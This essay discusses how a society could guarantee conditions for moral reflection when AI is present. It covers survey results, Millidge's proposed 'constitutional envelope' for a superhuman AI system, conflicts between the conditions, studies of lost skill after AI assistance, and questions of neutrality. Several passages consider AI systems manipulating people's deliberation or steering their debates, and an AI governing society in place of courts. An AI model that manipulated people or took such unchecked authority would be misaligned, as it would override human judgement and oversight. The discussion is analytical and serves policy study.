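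Agreement was higher for the ideal society and lower when the outcome went against the respondent, most of all on abortion. Even then, the average respondent leaned towards accepting every procedure except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular procedure. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence that people may accept a process of reflection while disagreeing with its results, and they suggest aiming AI systems at such a process instead of particular moral beliefs.

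One reason to discount the finding is that people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, as Hobbhahn and Landgrebe note. Most respondents also expected the procedures to move society towards their own views. This expectation correlated positively with approval, but the correlation was below 0.5 for every procedure, so it explains only part of the approval. Respondents also gave up nothing by accepting defeat in an imaginary society. A believer who mildly agreed with a procedure might object if a simulated parliament legalized what she regards as murder.

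Hobbhahn and colleagues then asked harder questions and found that support weakened when the people making the decision held moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondent's. This condition is closer to real politics than a society of benevolent geniuses, because somebody has to set up and run any actual procedure, and some citizens will always regard that person as an opponent. *Aligned with who*, which reports the same researchers' 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans, found that the current default way of choosing an AI system's values would lead to the arrangement respondents liked least.

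## Combining the conditions, and where they conflict

No single condition protects everything the guarantee is for. Free people may forget how to argue, and people who consent to each change may still drift far from where they began. A drafter will therefore probably want several conditions at once, and someone to maintain them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge published the fullest recent attempt to combine such conditions in August 2026, in an essay he calls highly speculative. He proposes that a superhuman AI system maintain them instead of a court.

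### Millidge's constitutional envelope

Millidge rejects two simpler goals for such a system: pure obedience and the pursuit of a finished theory of the good. A system that only obeyed would leave its owners with almost no checks, because a ruler with loyal machines no longer has to keep soldiers and workers content. The second goal would require somebody to settle moral philosophy within a few years. He wants a system that preserves the conditions for moral inquiry and leaves the inquiry to people, acting when society nears one of a set of limits and otherwise doing very little. The inquiry could go on indefinitely, whereas he thinks people often imagine the long reflection as a single phase that ends with an answer.

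He calls the limits a constitutional envelope and offers six as a first attempt:

- Non-irreversibility: nobody may close off a possible future without an extremely good reason. If a large majority wants to return to an earlier arrangement, that option should still exist. Steps that abolish governance or remove independent judges face very high hurdles.
- Retrievability and transparent updates: present and future moral ideas must stay intelligible to each other. Every major change leaves a record of its reasons, so that people can undo it if it proves mistaken. Ideally the archive would include preserved minds from each period, whom later people could consult.
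- Plurality and non-domination: no single judge decides everything, and nobody, including the AI, may punish anyone outside recognised legal channels. Millidge's model is the citizen who sues the government and wins. Separate copies of the AI could even act as judge and defender, if the judge can really rule against the rest.
- Slack and local autonomy: society gives resources to people whose values do not look obviously good, because a new way of living will usually look worse than an established one at first. The AI leaves people alone unless they threaten others or the whole system.
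- A rights floor: everyone who clearly counts morally today continues to count. Each has at least protection from killing and torture, enough to live on, and access to the institutions that govern moral change.
- Independent moral agency: people go on thinking and acting for themselves. The AI may not absorb them into one mind or stage-manage their debates towards a conclusion it has picked.

Within these limits, the system divides its confidence among many moral theories and changes the division only as much as new evidence requires. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 to the view that animals matter as much as people, 0.3 to the view that they matter somewhat, and 0.5 to the view that they don't matter. New research on pain then raises the probability that they matter at all from 0.5 to 0.8. The smallest change, measured by relative entropy, multiplies the first two probabilities by 1.6,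 giving 0.32 and 0.48, and lowers the third to 0.2. The first two keep their ratio because the research doesn't bear on it.

Millidge calls this maximum entropy morality because it assumes no more than the evidence supports. But davidad explains in *davidad's shortform* that a distribution has an entropy only relative to some starting measure. If the system had begun with the three views equally likely, the same research would have left the first two at 0.4 each. If someone had split the third view into four near-identical versions and treated all six views as equally likely, the probability that animals don't matter would have started at two-thirds. Millidge suggests starting from our existing moral opinions and discounting theories that resemble one another, but someone still has to decide whose opinions to use and what counts as a resemblance.

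Millidge acknowledges that he keeps "moral evidence" deliberately vague. It includes preferences, expressions of suffering, thought experiments, past changes in ethics and research on consciousness. A slaveholder's preferences would presumably count, and it is unclear whether a passage of scripture would. To stop anyone from rigging the evidence, Millidge wants independent validators and a permanent public log. A log would show what the system had taken in, but it would be much less use against the office that steers a population by choosing among true arguments, because the problem there is what the office left out.

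Non-manipulation is a larger gap, since the last limit depends on it. Millidge says it should be a core constraint and that somebody must formalize it, but he has no specific proposal. He sees no bright line between helpful and harmful persuasion, and he would not necessarily want people to deliberate without any AI help. He suggests only that a well-made AI should know when it is deliberately manipulating someone and refrain. This would not cover unintended influence, such as the feedback loop Qiu and colleagues modelled. Millidge also considers giving people rival AI advisers, but expects that to be unstable and not closely tied to the truth.

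Millidge accepts that his limits contain moral views, which he hopes are thin enough for most people to share. In a footnote, he jokes that "Sovereign is he who decides the constraint", adapting a line from the jurist Carl Schmitt.

### Four conflicts

A bundle can hold together only if its conditions are compatible, and several of them conflict.

**Diversity and shared standards.** *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus, 2018) treats moral diversity as a resource for discovering better ways of living. In a reply to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Gaus (2018) supports this with Hong and Page's model but also describes a dilemma. The outlooks people could learn the most from are often so strange that nobody can make sense of them. In his example, a radical atheist wants to commit an evangelical Christian to an asylum, and the evangelical dismisses the atheist just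 as firmly.

Gaus's remedy is a chain of intermediaries. The evangelical will listen to a Roman Catholic scientist, who will listen to a broadminded secular scientist, who will listen to the atheist. Such chains exist, but they probably lose many ideas along the way. If each listener takes up one idea in five, only one in 125 gets from one end to the other. A drafter who required a common standard of argument would help more ideas get through, but by making the chain's members more alike.

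**Shelter and influence.** Shelter lets people put off acting while they think, but influence requires that their thinking make a difference. In Christiano's arrangement, AI systems earn and fight for Alice while she reflects. By the time she concludes that a treaty is wrong, her systems may have signed it. If she keeps interrupting them with instructions, her position again depends on how fast she thinks. A drafter could let the systems handle routine business and make irreversible steps wait. But if those steps must wait until everyone has finished thinking, the slowest thinkers have a veto over people who are ready to act. Millidge discusses a similar problem with vetoes for minority moral views, and suggests a limited budget of them so that nobody can block everything.

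Reversibility is harder to guarantee for learning than for laws, which a parliament can repeal. People can't easily unlearn a fact, and a believer who has had doubts can't simply return to her earlier faith. Restoring that faith would mean erasing her memory, which the freedom condition rules out. So a right to go back can cover institutions and changes that people choose to undo, but not everything a society has learned.

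Millidge's own limits can also conflict here. Suppose a society creates a million conscious digital people and a large majority later regrets it. Returning to the earlier state would mean deleting them, which the rights floor forbids if it covers people created after it took effect. The list doesn't rank its limits, so the AI would have to choose. Millidge does discuss a more general tension, which is that very specific values are fragile and leave little room to correct mistakes, while very general ones can drift into something nobody today would recognise as good.

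**Free choice and a comparison group.** To find out whether AI advice weakens judgement, an inspector needs people who have gone without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports arithmetic and reading experiments in which people lost access to AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. Without the comparison group, the drop might have been mistaken for tiredness.

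*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of several colonoscopy centres in which doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of cases before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Because the study had no comparison group, other changes over the same period could explain some or all of the fall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that no existing finding supports a claim about whole populations, whether of benefit or harm.

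Meanwhile, it is getting harder to find people who could serve as a comparison. In 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. AI now appears to speed people up, but METR calls the new figures an unreliable signal. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which explains some of the reluctance.

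A comparison group for moral judgement would have to last much longer. Compelling people to join it would breach their freedom, and raising children without AI to study them would be worse. An inspector could copy the shorter, higher-paid experiments that METR is considering, but a month without advice can't show what a life without it would have been like. Society A might serve as a comparison because its people already live that way, but it differs from Society C in many ways besides AI.

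### Verdicts on the four societies

The table applies the main specifications to the four imaginary societies: A, which bans enhancement and AI moral advice; B, which enhances people with their consent; C, which consults an AI; and D, which follows religious authority. Their descriptions are short, so many verdicts are estimates.

| Specification | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
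| Freedom from interference | Disputed: police seize tools people may think with | Passes for adults, but the law ignores children | Passes: nobody has to ask the AI | Disputed: a narrow upbringing may be interference |
| Ability | Likely passes: people argue unaided | Likely passes: memory and speed have improved | Mixed: some can't explain their views | Likely passes: members study and question |
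| Practice | Passes: debates last for years | Unknown: consent forms don't record debate | Mixed: people reject the AI's opinion less and less | Passes if study within a faith counts |
| Influence | Passes unless rivals force its hand | Passes unless clinics steer people | Doubtful: the AI's opinion usually prevails | Fails for most: interpreters settle doctrine |
| Later self approves of changes | Likely passes: they come from open argument | Passes, but new motives approve of themselves | Likely passes: users trust the AI's record | Passes if adults are grateful for their upbringing |
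| Only unenhanced minds count | Passes: enhancement is illegal | Fails: few unaltered people remain | Passes: nobody is enhanced | Likely passes: its methods are study and teaching |
| Any mind counts, with consent to changes | Passes: nobody has been altered | Passes on consent, if people can still reflect | Passes: no alterations to consent to | Likely passes, for the same reason |
| People grasp their own reasons | Likely passes: they must persuade one another | Likely passes: they reason well | Fails for those who cite the AI's record | Fails for those who cite only a ruling |
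| Well-founded trust is enough | Fails anyone who would sensibly trust an AI | Passes: people may choose whom to trust | Passes if users judge the AI conscientiously | Passes if members judge the interpreters so |
| Wide range of views, informed exit | Likely passes: disagreement is public | Doubtful: popular enhancements may make people alike | Doubtful: advisers are similar | Fails: children hear little of other lives |
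| Shelter from competition | Fails beside a much stronger neighbour | Fails: employers favour the enhanced | Unknown: nothing protects slow thinkers | Doubtful: a richer neighbour attracts the young |
| Millidge's six limits | Fails on slack: it bans private experiments | Doubtful: many changes may be permanent | Doubtful: one adviser may become the only judge | Doubtful: interpreters are nearly the only judges |

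The table has no row for an idealized procedure, because an inspector can't apply one by looking at a society. Under such a procedure, any of the four societies would pass if its laws matched the forecast of what people would conclude.

Small changes to the specification reverse several verdicts. Society B fails if only unenhanced minds count but passes if consent is enough. Society D passes under Kukathas's version of the right of exit but fails under Galston's. Society A does well on most rows but fails the test of whether people may trust the source they have best reason to trust.

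Societies C and D both fail if people must grasp their own reasons, and both pass if well-founded trust is enough. Many readers will still feel that one is much worse than the other. A secular reader who condemns deference to priests but accepts deference to an AI needs some other reason to distinguish them, as does a religious reader with the opposite reaction. The secular reader might say that the AI presents several sides and the interpreters usually don't. The religious reader might say that members of the faith can study for years and become interpreters, while nobody can become the AI. Both points are fair, and a drafter who accepted either would have to write it into the rule.

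Counting passes would not identify the best society, because several rows overlap and the choice of rows already favours some societies.

### Whether any specification can be neutral

A believer from Society D could object that every row imposes somebody else's idea of good thinking. The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. A specification that an enforcer can use must reject some ways of forming or changing views.
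2. To reject some ways and accept others is to rely on a view about which ways are good.
3. Reasonable people disagree about that.
4. A specification that relies on one side's view takes that side.
5. So every usable specification takes sides.
6. So nobody can justify one specification over another, and the choice comes down to power.

The first premise is sound, because a promise that nothing could break would not protect anyone. Gaus faced a similar objection, that any theory of people's outlooks already imposes a standard on them. He answered that a theorist must say what an outlook is but need not sort outlooks into good and bad. That is a good answer for a theorist, but whoever enforces the guarantee has to sort them.

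The second premise is true, but in a weaker sense than it first appears. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and called the last "undoubtedly impossible". A ban on secretly drugging people hinders Elsa's jazz cult more than a chess club, so it is not neutral in effect. But its drafter need not aim to discourage jazz or think chess a better way to live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of a neutral state generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. The drafter does rely on the view that nobody should alter a person's mind without that person's knowledge. This is a view about good ways of changing minds, so the premise holds, though it commits the drafter to very little.

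The third premise concerns disagreement, which varies by condition. Hardly any tradition defends secretly drugging its own members, but many defend teaching children a single faith. So the argument is much stronger against some conditions than others.

The fourth premise is correct but treats taking sides as all or nothing. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) notes that even neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom *Embracing Contradiction* also cites, accepted that complete neutrality is unattainable but held that neutrality can come in degrees. A rule takes a side even if only people who want to drug others would reject it, but it does so much less than a rule that discounts everyone with an implant.

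The fifth step therefore holds, and a drafter should admit it, but the sixth doesn't follow. Even if neither of two rules is neutral, one can have far better reasons behind it or do less damage to people who disagree. Having no guarantee wouldn't be neutral either, because it would favour whoever was best at influencing others. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* similarly argues that an AI system can't become neutral by inaction.

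### Asking for less

If every specification favors some views over others, a drafter might try to favor them as little as possible. There are at least three ways to do this.

The guarantee could state only prohibitions, banning the worst practices, such as punishing thoughts, secret drugging and irreversible handoffs, without describing good deliberation. It would cover the cases people disagree about least and those courts handle best.

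The most important prohibition would be the one on manipulation, a term Millidge couldn't define. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how AI systems should answer political questions, has the same problem. It asks for the strongest arguments on each side, excluding deceptive and manipulative ones, but finds the existing definitions hard to apply objectively and consistently. A list of specific acts, such as an AI system concealing which way it has been instructed to push, would be easier to enforce but also easier to evade. Prohibitions also do nothing to protect ability or practice.

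The guarantee could protect several forms of deliberation side by side. It would count as kept if something like each of the four societies survived and people could move between them. This would insure against choosing the wrong specification. If each form had a 30 per cent chance of missing some grave moral mistake, and the chances were independent, the chance that all four missed it would be less than 1 per cent. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, particularly if one company supplied both the clinics in Society B and the advisers in Society C. Each society could also compare itself with the others, without anyone being forced into a control group.

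However, it moves the dispute to the rules that govern all the societies. Someone has to decide what Society D must teach its children about the other three, and whether Society A may stop its citizens from crossing the border for an implant and coming home. Someone has to stop Society B if it grows rich enough to buy the others out. Someone also has to decide which forms of society deserve protection. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* assumes two main sides on each issue, and compares deciding what to leave out to the problem Wikipedia editors face when they exclude "fringe" positions. Protecting four forms leaves out a fifth, perhaps a society that hands its moral decisions to AI systems and is content.

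The guarantee should secure agreement from people who support it for different reasons. A liberal and a bishop, for example, can both sign it even if they read it as protecting different freedoms. Rawls hoped for an agreement of roughly this kind, and Gaus defends his own "Open Society" by arguing that many outlooks could accept it. *The Value of a Non-Ideal* (2019) argues that Gaus's case has four weaknesses that together greatly limit what it establishes.

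According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the political theorist Ryan Muldoon argues that the values people share may be too thin to resolve their deepest conflicts, and that people with different outlooks don't describe those conflicts in the same way. A liberal and a parent in Society D could sign the same guarantee of reflection and then, in a dispute over schools, each sincerely believe that the other was breaking it. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a somewhat similar problem, since its parties accepted a right to freedom of thought whose content is still unclear.

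A drafter could raise some of the dispute before anyone signs by asking the parties to agree on how the guarantee applies to particular cases, as well as on its text. The cases might include Elsa's drugs, the believer who makes his own faith unshakeable, and a fourteen-year-old in Society D who asks to attend a school abroad. The parties would probably agree quickly on the first and argue for a long time about the other two. Fewer would sign, but those who did would know more about what they had promised.
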